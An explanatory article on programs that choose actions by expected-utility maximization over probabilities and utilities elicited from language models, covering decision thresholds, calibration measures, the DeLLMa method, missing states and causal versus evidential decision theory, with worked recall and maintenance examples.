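# Expected-utility maximization in code over probabilities and utilities supplied by a language model

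## What an expected-utility wrapper is

An expected-utility wrapper is a computer program that gets probabilities from a language model and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. In many designs, the model also supplies the utilities, which measure how good or bad each result would be. The program's code multiplies each utility by its probability, adds up the products for each option and picks the option with the largest total. The best-known wrapper is *DeLLMa*, which Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024) built for problems such as a farmer's choice of crop.

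The calculation comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice in philosophy, economics and statistics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how to choose means to one's ends, though it faces challenges over infinite values, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Anyone who builds a wrapper accepts this theory for the decision at hand. It is still an open question how far to trust a correct rule's output when its inputs come from a language model and may be wrong.

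### The rule and the recall decision

An option is an action the program can choose. A state is one possible version of the unknown facts that affect how good an option turns out to be. Each option has an outcome in each state, and a utility is a number for how good that outcome is. The probability of a state is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the state is, and the probabilities of all the states sum to 1. Probabilities and utilities that come from a model's answers are called elicited probabilities and elicited utilities.

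The expected utility of an option a is the average of its utilities over the states, weighted by probability:

EU(a) = sum over states of P(state) × U(state, a)

The formula in this form assumes that the choice of option does not alter the probabilities of the states. That holds for a firm deciding whether to recall a batch of goods that may be defective, since a recall does not change how the factory made the batch. Suppose a needless recall costs the firm 1 and a missed defect costs it 9, in whatever unit it likes. With the right decision as the zero point in each state, the utilities are:

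| Option | Batch is defective | Batch is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | −1 |
| No recall | −9 | 0 |

Let p be the probability of a defect. Then EU(recall) = −(1 − p) and EU(no recall) = −9p. If the model supplies p = 0.05, the expected utility is −0.95 for recalling and −0.45 for not recalling, so the code leaves the batch on sale. At p = 0.15, the expected utilities are −0.85 and −1.35, so the code recalls the batch. It does so even though the batch is 85% likely to be sound, because leaving a defective batch on sale is nine times as bad as recalling a sound one.

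The point where the choice flips is the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has the higher expected utility in a two-option problem. Write cFP for the cost of a false positive (acting when there was no need) and cFN for the cost of a false negative (failing to act when there was). The two options are equally good when (1 − p) × cFP = p × cFN, and solving for p gives

p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

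which in the recall case is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, derive the same formula and add a useful reduction for problems that come with payoffs rather than error costs: in each state, subtract every option's payoff from the best payoff available there. A firm's accountant might object, for instance, that a recall costs 1 even when the batch really is defective, and that a defect left on the market costs 10. Measured against the best option in each state, the missed defect still costs 9 more than it had to and the needless recall 1 more, so the threshold stays at 0.1. Only the ratio matters, and costs of 100 and 900 would give the same answer.

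With more than two options, the formula for expected utility still applies, but there is no single threshold. If the firm could also inspect the batch at a cost of 0.3 and be certain to find any defect, inspection would have the highest expected utility for every p between about 0.03 and 0.7.

When the firm fixes the utilities, the model affects the wrapper's output only through p. The belief-implied choice is the option with the highest expected utility under the model's elicited probability. It can differ from the direct decision, which is the choice the model makes when given the problem and asked what to do.

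### Measuring whether probabilities are any good

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, if a model is calibrated, 30% of the batches to which it gives a 30% chance of a defect should turn out to be defective. A single prediction is not enough to check calibration, because the event either happens or it does not. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) catalogues 82 measures of calibration.

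In a made-up record of 100 past batches, the model assigned a 0.05 probability of being defective to 60 batches, and 3 of those (5%) were defective. It assigned 0.15 to the other 40, and 10 of those (25%) were defective. Its probabilities were therefore calibrated for the first group and too low for the second.

Expected calibration error summarizes such a record in one number. The procedure sorts predictions into bins of similar probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions. For this record, the result is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. The usual formula, as in *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), uses only a model's confidence in its most likely answer. That is too narrow for a wrapper with three or more states, because an expected utility depends on every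 probability, including the small ones attached to the worst outcomes. Lane raises the same concern about safety-critical uses. The score can also jump when a slight change in one prediction moves it into a different bin.

The Brier score, which does not use bins, is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and the score on the record above is 0.1075. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the Brier score as strictly proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. Expected calibration error is not strictly proper. A model that assigned every batch a probability of 0.13, the overall defect rate, would have a calibration error of zero on this record, but its forecasts would not help the firm identify which batches are more likely to be defective.

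An identity derived in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows where the difference lies:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between stated probability and frequency, here 0.004. Resolution is how far the groups' frequencies spread around the overall rate, here 0.0096, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and is 0.13 × 0.87 = 0.1131. The model that always outputs 0.13 has perfect reliability and no resolution, so its Brier score is 0.1131, slightly worse than the miscalibrated model's. The costs differ much more. With a threshold of 0.1, the constant forecast makes the code recall all 100 batches, 87 of them needlessly, at a cost of 87. The miscalibrated model's forecasts lead to 30 needless recalls and 3 missed defects, at a cost of 57. A builder who compared only calibration error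 would choose the constant model, even though it costs 30 more.

### Three places to put the rule

A firm can use a language model to help with the recall in three ways, which differ in how much of the decision the code determines.

| Arrangement | Fixed outside the model | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides | The wording of the problem and any costs stated in it | The probability, the use of the costs, the choice |
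| The model computes expected values in its answer | The wording, plus the rule as an instruction | The probability, the arithmetic, the comparison, the choice |
| Code computes expected values | The formula, the arithmetic and the choice of the maximum; also the costs, if the firm sets them | The probability; the utilities, if the program asks for them; often the lists of options and states |

In the first arrangement, the firm can write "a missed defect is nine times as bad as a needless recall" in the prompt, but nothing guarantees that the answer will reflect that ratio. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models follow such instructions in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields (screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments) and inferred the probability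 at which the model switched from one action to the other. They stated each cost ratio, including the recall's 9 to 1, in three equivalent ways: as a target probability, a pair of error costs and a bet. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, the strongest, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the instructed thresholds. Weaker models switched at different points depending on the wording, and often acted only at a higher probability when the action was a bet.

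The second arrangement puts the rule into the prompt. *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) provides a template in which the model generates candidate answers, estimates the expected value of each component of the goal for each candidate, combines the estimates by a stated formula and returns the candidate with the highest result. On a film recommendation task with three leading models, this prompt gave better recommendations than requests in everyday language. Marom compared only prompts, so the result supports stating the goal precisely but does not show whether the model or a program should do the calculation.

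How often models get the last step wrong depends on the model. Yamin and colleagues ran six small models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, on 200 cases from 20 public datasets, varying the costs and the wording while holding the evidence fixed. When the prompt asked only for a probability and an action, between a quarter and a half of each model's decisions contradicted the probability stated in the same response. With instructions to estimate the probability and compare expected values, three of the models cut that to 5–8%, while the other three still erred on 15% or more. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.5, a larger model, acted in line with its stated probabilities 87–90% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and 98–100% of the time at medium reasoning effort. The 100% came when they gave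 the model its own earlier probability without the evidence and asked only for the action.

So the third arrangement, the wrapper, removes a large error from small models and a very small one from a strong model that reasons before answering. A second advantage, which the arithmetic doesn't show, is that the prompt for the probability can leave out the costs. In Yamin and colleagues' experiments, adding the payoffs to the prompt moved the small models' stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 beyond sampling noise when they answered directly, even though the evidence was the same. With a threshold of 0.1, a shift of that size can decide the recall by itself.

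None of this corrects an inaccurate probability. If the model outputs a 0.05 probability of a defect for a batch whose true probability is 0.3, the code does the arithmetic correctly and still leaves the batch on sale.

### The argument for a separate control layer

*Position: agentic AI orchestration should be Bayes-consistent* (Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues, 2026) makes a fuller case for keeping the rule outside the model. The control layer of an AI system is the software that decides which model or tool to call next, when to stop and when to hand over to a person. The paper proposes that this layer treat language models as black boxes that supply evidence. It would hold a probability for whatever the decision depends on, revise it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, and pick the action with the highest expected utility. It would make another model call only if the expected gain exceeded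 the price.

They argue that the system needs a separate belief about the task because a language model's internal probabilities concern the next fragment of text. Those probabilities can be sharp while the system is still unsure about what matters, such as whether the batch is defective, and the reverse also happens.

The most obvious benefit is that costs are explicit. If the firm learns that a missed defect costs 19 rather than 9, it can move the threshold to 0.05 by changing one number, without rewording a prompt or retraining a model. Papamarkou and colleagues would also treat costs as uncertain and revise them based on feedback. Because the code makes the choice from the numbers alone, the same numbers always produce the same choice, though the numbers themselves may still vary with how someone phrases the case. Papamarkou and colleagues also want systems to log beliefs and decisions.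 After a bad recall, an auditor could use the log to see whether the probability or the cost was wrong, which is hard to establish from a paragraph of advice. The log does not explain why the model gave a probability of 0.15, but they respond to the worry that numbers alone hide the reasoning by saying that the system can keep the model's text too.

Their controller is more cautious than a simple wrapper because it does not take an elicited probability at face value. They note that such figures can be systematically overconfident. The controller treats the model's message as a noisy observation and gives it a weight, which is an exponent on the strength of the evidence. The weight the designer chooses can change the decision even when the rule and the costs stay the same. As an invented example, suppose 5% of batches are defective and the model's report is four times as likely to appear for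 a defective batch as for a sound one. At full weight, the probability of a defect rises to about 0.17 and the firm recalls the batch. At a weight of one half, the factor of four becomes its square root, two, so the probability reaches only about 0.095 and the batch stays on sale.

Papamarkou and colleagues discuss several rival views, including that the language model itself should become Bayesian, which would make a layer on top unnecessary. They answer that efforts to do this have not produced a major breakthrough in training, and that even if the model were Bayesian, someone would still have to weigh costs and choose actions. They concede that a controller fed by poorly calibrated models can be miscalibrated too, and say only that the approach is still worth exploring.

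A more practical objection is that prompting and hand-built workflows already work well enough. Proponents of explicit probabilities grant that there is little evidence that such systems suffer from lacking them, above all in short, low-stakes tasks where people can easily correct mistakes. But they argue that the need grows with longer tasks, higher stakes and more tools, as uncertainty accumulates and sources of evidence start to overlap. This is plausible but untested by experiment, and they offer their worked examples as starting points, not complete algorithms. For a single decision with stated costs, the near-perfect record of GPT-5.5 with reasoning on supports the objection, at least as far as the arithmetic goes.

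Others accept that a formal method is needed but doubt that it has to be expected-utility maximization. Robust control guards against the worst case, and reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error. Neither requires an explicit probability for each state. Papamarkou and colleagues respond that explicit beliefs are useful when a system must decide whether more information is worth getting, or when to abstain and call a human expert. The recall is such a decision if inspection is an option.

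The most serious objection to wrappers, discussed in the paper's appendix, is that turning a model's free-form message into a probability is a difficult modelling step, so the control layer may only move the problem of uncertainty. The proposed answer is that the designer can learn how messages relate to outcomes from past cases, recalibrate as results arrive, and give less weight to sources that prove unreliable. This works where outcomes are quick and numerous, as with code that passes or fails its tests, but a firm that confirms two or three defective batches a year has very little data to learn from.

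## Listing the options and the states of the world

A builder first lists the options and the states that the formula needs. In Liu and colleagues' *DeLLMa*, the user supplies a goal, a set of possible actions and some background text, and the language model adds no actions. A farmer might list "apple: 10 acres" and "avocado: 10 acres", and the code returns one of the two.

### Missing options

The code cannot pick an option that nobody listed. In the recall decision, suppose the firm forgets to list inspecting the batch, which costs 0.3. At a defect probability of 0.1, recalling and not recalling both have an expected utility of −0.9, while inspection would have −0.3. Even if the probability and the arithmetic are correct, the code will pick an option with three times the expected loss of inspection.

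*Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) describes two options that a designer can add to almost any problem. The first is to abstain, in which case the system declines to act and may pass the case to a person or a larger model. The second is a "safe" action, which gives up the best possible result for a utility guaranteed in every state compatible with the evidence. The code also needs a utility for abstaining, which can be a fixed penalty or, if the designer wants to judge the whole system and not just the program, the utility of whatever action the person finally takes.

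Conditional plans are also easy to overlook. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published 1954) describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to check it, or throw it away. If the cook would have to choose something else to eat after ruining the omelet, Savage replaces the first option with several, such as "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Similarly, "sell the batch, and recall it if ten customers complain" is a separate option for the firm, and it may beat both recalling now and never recalling.

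*DeLLMa* has no options for mixed planting, such as five acres of each fruit, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work. They measure utility by price times yield, so a split field's expected utility always lies between those of the two single crops, and leaving it out doesn't lower the best expected utility available. But for a farmer who would lose the farm after one bad year, utility is not proportional to revenue, and splitting the field could be the best choice.

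### How *DeLLMa* builds its states

The language model supplies the states. Liu and colleagues prompt it to name k factors that could affect the goal, and then l plausible values for each factor. They found that fewer than five values per factor were enough. A state has one value for each factor, so there are l^k states.

For apples against avocados, the example has six factors: California's climate, supply-chain disruption, and the change in price and in yield for each fruit. Each factor has three possible values, which gives 3^6 = 729 states. The model rates only how likely each value of each factor is, which takes 6 × 3 = 18 scores, and the code computes the probability of any state from those scores by treating the factors as independent. With all seven fruits in the study, there are 16 factors, and 48 scores cover about 43 million states. The code then samples states because it could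 not work through them all.

The weak point is the choice of values. The prompt asks for the three most likely values of each factor. In the published example, the model gave "continued drought", "mild improvement" and "significant improvement" for the climate, and "minor", "moderate" and "severe" for supply-chain disruption. These lists omit a worse drought and a year without disruption. The code rescales the scores for each factor to sum to 1, so any value not listed gets a probability of zero. The price and yield factors avoid this because "increase", "no change" and "decrease" cover every case, but a 2% fall and a 60% fall both count as "decrease".

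Liu and colleagues tested the effect of a missing factor by deleting one at random. This lowered the share of farming problems in which the program chose the best crop from 60.0% to 55.0% with GPT-4, from 40.8% to 34.2% with Claude 3 and from 47.5% to 42.5% with Gemini 1.5. Adding redundant or irrelevant factors also lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points. They concluded that the method is robust to such changes with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The evidence for this is thin because a fall of five points is only six of the 120 problems, all of which draw on the same seven fruits in the same year. Random deletion also shows only the average effect of omitting a factor, and a builder has more reason to worry about the worst omission.

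### What a missing state costs

In the recall case, suppose a batch has an ordinary defect with probability 0.05 and can also be contaminated, with probability 0.02. Leaving a contaminated batch on sale has utility −100, and recalling it has utility 0. With all three states on the list, the expected utility is −0.93 for recalling and −0.45 − 2 = −2.45 for not recalling, so the code recalls the batch. If nobody thinks of contamination, the code rescales the other two probabilities to about 0.051 and 0.949. It then gets −0.95 for recalling and −0.46 for not recalling, so it leaves a batch that may be contaminated on sale.

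In general, if q is the probability of the missing state,

EU(a) = (1 − q) × EU_listed(a) + q × U(missing state, a)

where EU_listed is the figure the code computes. The listed states favor leaving the batch on sale by 0.49. The missing state reverses the right choice if recalling is better there by more than 0.98 × 0.49 / 0.02, which is 24. No later step can make up for the omission, because neither q nor the utilities in the missing state ever enter the program. The probabilities of the listed states could be perfectly calibrated relative to each other and the answer would be the same.

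The formula also implies that leaving out a state does no harm if every option does equally well in it, however likely the state is. Leaving out a state in which the leading option does very badly is dangerous, and a prompt for the most likely values is a poor way to find such states. A builder can add a second prompt that asks, for each option, when people would most regret choosing it.

### Small worlds and catch-all states

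Savage defines a state as a description of the world "leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". Taken to the extreme, this definition would require a person to choose one plan for a whole life in light of everything that might happen. Savage calls that "utterly ridiculous", because people cannot plan even a picnic or a game of chess this way. In practice they reason about small worlds, which are simplified models of parts of what he calls the grand world. Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage restricted his theory to small worlds and that modern Bayesians treat it as if it always applied.

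The right way to reduce the number of states is to merge them. A carton of twelve eggs, each good or rotten, has 4,096 possible states, but someone who cares only about the one brown egg can merge these into two states of 2,048 each. Savage forms a small world this way, and he would drop a state only if the person regards it as virtually impossible. *DeLLMa* merges states when it sorts price changes into three bins, but it drops states when it keeps only the three most likely kinds of weather.

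Merging states loses nothing if the utility of the merged state is the average of the utilities of the states inside it, weighted by their probabilities. The firm's cost of 9 for a missed defect could be such an average, if 90% of defects are cosmetic and cost 2 while 10% are dangerous and cost 72 (1.8 + 7.2 = 9). Someone asked about a typical defect would say 2. Using that figure would raise the decision threshold from 0.1 to 1/3, and a batch with a defect probability of 0.15 would stay on sale. The average can also change from case to case. If a supplier warns of a dangerous fault, 9 is too low for that batch, and the firm should split "defective" into two states. Savage offers no general rule for choosing a small world and considers it a matter of judgment and experience.

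He also found a subtler problem. Within a small world, even a definite prize such as a car is worth more or less depending on facts outside it. A person's choices can then satisfy all of his axioms and still imply the wrong probabilities. The probability of an event B that an observer would infer from the choices is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g)

where P is the grand-world probability and h − g is how much better one prize is than another. Suppose a drought has a probability of 0.25 and a cash bonus is worth three times as much to a farmer in a drought as in a normal year. The farmer's choices between bonuses would suggest a drought probability of 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.5. A wrapper that infers probabilities from a model's choices between bets could go wrong in this way, whereas a direct question about the drought would not. Savage thought the danger remote but admitted that he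 had no practical test for it.

Adding a catch-all state, "something else", partly fixes an incomplete list. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes a way to give this state a probability. The method sorts a model's possible verbal answers into the declared states and keeps a further category for answers that express none of them. The probability of that category is a rough estimate of q, because the category includes irrelevant answers and misses possibilities that the model would never mention.

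Choosing a utility for the catch-all is harder. If the builder enters the same utility for every option, the catch-all adds the same amount to every total and cannot change the choice. The builder can learn more by using the earlier formula to find how much better recalling the batch would have to be in the unlisted state to change the choice. With q = 0.02, recalling would have to be better than leaving the batch on sale by more than 24, and a person can judge whether a difference that large is plausible. With q = 0.2 and the same margin, an advantage of about 2 is enough, and the code should probably hand the case to a person.

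Listing the states in advance is even harder for an agent with open-ended tasks. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) notes that the standard models of sequential decisions require the set of states, and the probabilities of moving between them, to be fixed before anyone knows the task. It proposes that the agent instead construct states as it works and check each one. A wrapper for a single decision avoids most of this difficulty because the user describes the problem first.

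### States that depend on the option

Like the recall calculation, *DeLLMa* gives each state a single probability that does not depend on the option chosen. This works for the farmer, whose ten acres will not affect the price of avocados. A ministry deciding whether to advise every grower in California to plant them would need separate probabilities for each option, because its advice could change the price.

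Suppose a firm is deciding whether to service a machine. Maintenance costs 5 and an accident costs 100. The probability of an accident is 0.02 with maintenance and 0.20 without, so

EU(maintain) = −5 − 0.02 × 100 = −7

EU(skip) = −0.20 × 100 = −20

and the firm should service the machine. Now suppose the program asks only once how likely an accident is. A model that considers maintenance as likely as not would answer 0.11, halfway between the two figures. The code then gets −5 − 11 = −16 for maintaining and −11 for skipping, and wrongly skips maintenance.

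Better calibration cannot fix this. If the firm services half its machines, chosen at random, 11% of all machines will have accidents and the 0.11 is perfectly calibrated. Any probability shared by both options gives the wrong answer, because skipping is better by exactly 5 whether or not there is an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who makes the same mistake. The student reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they will pass or fail, and so decides not to study, overlooking that studying makes passing more likely.

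The simplest fix is to ask for the probabilities separately for each option. With n options and m states, the code then needs n × m probabilities, while *DeLLMa*'s formula needs m. A builder can save effort by asking separately only about the states that the options affect.

### Evidential and causal probabilities

Even a separate question for each option can be interpreted in more than one way. "Given that the firm services the machine, how likely is an accident?" asks for a conditional probability, which is the probability that both maintenance and an accident occur, divided by the probability of maintenance. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built his theory on such probabilities. Titelbaum's textbook chapter *Decision Theory* presents Jeffrey's theory as an improvement on Savage's because it can handle states that depend on acts. Jeffrey's theory is now known as evidential decision theory,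 since a conditional probability measures how strongly an act is evidence for a state, even if the act has no effect on that state.

Suppose a fifth of the firm's machines are worn. A worn machine has an accident with probability 0.80 without service and 0.10 with it. For a sound machine, the probabilities are 0.05 and 0. The averages over all machines are still 0.20 without service and 0.02 with it, as before. But mechanics tend to service the machines that rattle, so they service 90% of the worn ones and only 10% of the sound ones. The records then show accidents in about 7% of serviced machines and about 7% of the others. From those figures, the code computes about −12 for maintaining and −7 for skipping, so it selects skipping, even though maintenance would cut the average risk by a factor of ten.

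A firm can follow Jeffrey's theory without making this mistake. The theory's probabilities are meant to reflect everything the decision maker knows, so a firm that knew the machine was worn would condition on that too. The mistake can still occur in a wrapper if the language model returns the frequency in the records when asked a "given that" question.

Causal decision theory uses probabilities that reflect what the act would cause. In Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 version, which follows a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker, the weight on each state is the probability of a conditional such as "if the firm were to service the machine, an accident would happen." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such conditionals cause problems when chance is involved. There may be no fact about whether a coin would land heads if someone tossed it, so the probabilities of these conditionals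 may not add up to 1 or may not exist.

David Lewis avoided this in 1981 by building causation into the states. His states are dependency hypotheses, each a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what the agent does now:

EU(A) = sum over K of P(K) × U(K and A)

If maintenance never causes accidents, three hypotheses about the machine are enough: it fails either way (0.02), it fails only without maintenance (0.18), or it runs safely either way (0.80). Maintaining then has an expected utility of −5 − 2 = −7, and skipping has −2 − 18 = −20. Savage's formula, which gives each state the same probability whatever the option, now gives the right answer because the choice doesn't affect which hypothesis is true.

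In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow describes a related condition from Lewis. A set of states is rich if someone who knew the act and the state would not change the value they assign to the result after learning which dependency hypothesis was true. "Accident" and "no accident" meet this condition here, because each determines the cost once the firm has decided about maintenance. They still gave the wrong answer when the options shared one probability of an accident. A builder therefore has to check both that each option and state together determine the utility and that the choice does not affect the states.

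Models may find Lewis's question hard to answer, and nobody can observe whether a serviced machine would have failed without maintenance. A formula that Brian Skyrms published in 1980 is easier to use. It separates factors K that the agent cannot influence from factors C that it can:

EU(A) = sum over K of P(K) × [sum over C of P(C | K and A) × U(C, K and A)]

Here K is whether the machine is worn and C is whether there is an accident. The language model first estimates the probability that the machine is worn, then the probability of an accident for each condition and option. With the figures above, the expected cost of skipping maintenance is 100 × (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 20, and that of maintaining is 5 + 100 × 0.2 × 0.10 = 7. The mechanics' habits no longer distort the result, provided that wear is the only thing that influences both maintenance and accidents. A builder can also keep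 the causal structure in the code. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) represents an act as an intervention, which sets a variable in a causal model to a chosen value, and the causal model then determines the effects.

The evidential and causal theories differ most clearly in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent can take a closed box, or that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is measured in dollars, the expected utility calculated from conditional probabilities is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. Taking one box has the higher expected utility on this calculation as long as the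 predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. On the causal theory, the choice can't change whether the money is in the closed box. If q is the probability that it is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000 more, for any q.

The problem has the same formal structure as the maintenance decision, because one option is better by a fixed amount in every state, but the two differ in whether the act affects which state occurs.

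| Basis of the formula | Question about the machine | Maintenance | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savage, with "accident" and "no accident" as states | How likely is an accident? | Skip | Both boxes |
| Jeffrey | Given that the firm services it, how likely is an accident? | Maintain | One box |
| Gibbard and Harper | If the firm were to service it, how likely is it that an accident would happen? | Maintain | Both boxes |
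| Lewis | How likely is it to fail only without maintenance, to fail either way, or to run safely either way? | Maintain | Both boxes |

The entries for maintenance use the original probabilities of 0.02 and 0.20. The error in the first row comes from the choice of states, and Savage's theory gives the right answer with Lewis's states. A builder's choice of wording helps determine which theory the code implements, though the builder may not know any of the theories. But a model may give the same number for "given that" and "if the firm were to". A builder can test for this by asking both questions about a case like the rattling machines, where the right answers differ.

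For ordinary business decisions, the causal question is safer, since the firm wants to prevent accidents and gains nothing from mere signs that they are unlikely. Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem. The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality, though the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that they can accept that, before the prediction is made, it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box. The builder of a wrapper likewise sets its disposition in advance by writing the program. If others will read the code and predict its choices, even a causal theorist could have reason to program it to take one box.

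A more realistic version is the Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Each of two players does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate, and each knows that the other thinks the same way. Two firms that set prices with the same wrapper and the same model are close to being such twins. If each program requests the probability that the rival keeps its price high given that its own firm does, the model's answer will be close to 1, and both firms may keep their prices high. If each program instead requests the probability that the rival would keep its price high if its own firm were to cut, the answer will be the same as if its own firm were not to cut, and both firms will cut.

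## Asking the model for probabilities

Once the program has a list of states, it prompts the language model for the probability of each one. It should request these probabilities before mentioning any payoffs, because payoffs can shift the model's answers. The code's choice can also depend on whether the answer is a percentage, a word or an average of ten percentages.

### Four ways to get a number

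The simplest prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1. It takes one call, works with any model and needs no conversion. Its main weakness is rounding. According to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), Xiong and colleagues found in 2024 that language models mostly gave their confidence in multiples of 5% and between 80% and 100%. That finding concerns models' confidence in their own answers, but rounding would do more harm in questions about rare events. In the recall example, contamination had a true probability of 0.02 and a loss of 100. Rounding 2% down to 0 would remove the main reason for recalling the batch, and rounding it up to 5% would make the expected loss 2.5 times its true value.

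The program can also ask for the probabilities of all the states in one prompt, which puts the alternatives side by side, but this does not always help. *Hearsay or Fact?* also cites a 2023 experiment by Tian and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave either one answer with its probability or four answers, each with a probability. Giving four answers instead of one lowered the calibration error on two sets of questions and raised it on a third.

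The builder can prompt the model for a word such as "likely" instead of a number, and have the code convert the word to a probability using a table. This suits vague evidence, which doesn't justify a precise figure, and a person checking the log can dispute "unlikely" more easily than 0.17. However, the forecast then depends partly on the probabilities the builder chose for the table.

Averaging repeated answers reduces noise. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked each model the same medical questions five times in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. GPT-5's answers to an identical question had a standard deviation of about 0.09 at high reasoning effort and 0.11 at minimal effort. With a decision threshold of 0.1, noise that large can change the decision on whether to recall a patient. At high effort, the average of five independent answers would have a standard deviation of about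 0.04.

The answers are independent only if the model reasons afresh each time. Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per field, then five answers after each piece, from Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. About half the variance in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had followed. If ρ is that share, σ² is the total variance, and the program samples n pieces of reasoning with m answers each, then

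variance of the average = σ² × [ρ/n + (1 − ρ)/(n × m)]

With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, the average of ten answers that follow the same reasoning has a standard deviation of 0.074. If each answer follows its own reasoning, the standard deviation falls to 0.032. Neither method corrects an error that all the answers share, such as overlooking a supplier's warning.

The prompt can also describe a scoring rule. The Brier score suits this because it is strictly proper, which means that the model gets the best expected score only by reporting the probability it believes. The rule should not be absolute error, which can reward misreporting. If the model believes the probability is p and reports r, the expected absolute error is p + (1 − 2p)r, which is lowest at r = 0 whenever p is below one half. A model that believed a defect had a probability of 0.3 would therefore do best by reporting 0.

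Stating a scoring rule in the prompt can help only if the model answers so as to score well. Yamin and colleagues compared a plain prompt with one that announced squared-error scoring. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, answers to the two prompts differed by 0.07 to 0.11, about as much as repeated answers to the plain prompt vary. For the smaller Llama-4 Scout, they differed by 0.22, more than twice its ordinary variation. The comparison doesn't show whether the answers became more accurate. For strong models, announcing a scoring rule seems to do little, and drawing more samples is a better use of the same effort.

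### *DeLLMa*'s forecasting step

*DeLLMa* uses words. For each value of each factor, Liu and colleagues have the model choose one of six grades, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The algorithm then has three steps:

1. Replace each grade with a number from a lookup table.
2. Divide the numbers for each factor by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Multiply the results across factors to get the probability of a state.

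In the published example, the model rated continued drought "very likely", a mild improvement "somewhat likely" and a significant improvement "unlikely". Suppose the table runs 0.95, 0.75, 0.60, 0.40, 0.25, 0.05 from the top grade to the bottom (these values are invented for illustration). The climate factor then becomes:

| Value | Grade | Table | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued drought | Very likely | 0.95 | 0.53 |
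| Mild improvement | Somewhat likely | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Significant improvement | Unlikely | 0.25 | 0.14 |

The grades describe each value separately and add up to 1.8, so normalizing them reduces "very likely" to little more than an even chance. The probability assigned to a word therefore depends on the other words in its list. If the model graded all three values "very unlikely", each would get a probability of one third, even though those grades would suggest that the list is incomplete.

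For supply chains, the same table gives severe disruption ("somewhat unlikely") a probability of 0.23. The probability of both drought and severe disruption is then 0.53 × 0.23, or about 0.12. With all six factors, the most probable of the 729 states has a probability of about 0.009.

The table also sets a minimum probability. If a builder scored the grades from 6 down to 1, no value of a three-value factor could have a probability below 1/13, or about 0.077. In the recall example, that would make the expected loss from contamination 7.7 instead of 2. A builder who cares about rare disasters should ask the model for a number, or use a table with much smaller entries at the bottom.

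To check the forecasts, Liu and colleagues recorded by hand what had happened to the factors. They reported expected calibration error and negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln(the forecast probability of the actual outcome). Lower values are better on both measures.

| Measure | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.062 | 0.064 | 0.142 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

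They called the calibration reasonable, and for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the first row looks good, but the second row looks much worse. A forecaster with no information would give each of three values a probability of one third and score ln 3, or about 1.10. If the published scores are averages per factor in natural logarithms, as is usual, none of the models did meaningfully better than that. Forecasts can have a low calibration error and still carry almost no information, as with the constant forecast of 0.13 in the recall record. The sample is also tiny, with only 16 factors across the farming problems, all from one year.

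Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. When they replaced the model's probabilities with equal ones, the program picked the best crop in two fewer of the 120 problems with both GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. With Claude 3, it did so in ten fewer, which is odd because Claude 3's forecasts had scored worst. So for two of the three models, the elicited probabilities barely improved the program's choices.

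### Factors that move together

To keep the computation simple, Liu and colleagues assume in the third step of the algorithm that the factors are independent. Suppose a drought has a probability of 0.3 and a supply disruption has a probability of 0.2. Multiplying them gives a probability of 0.06 for both. But a drought can disrupt supply, so the true joint probability could be higher, such as 0.15. Given only the two individual probabilities, it could be anything from 0 to 0.2.

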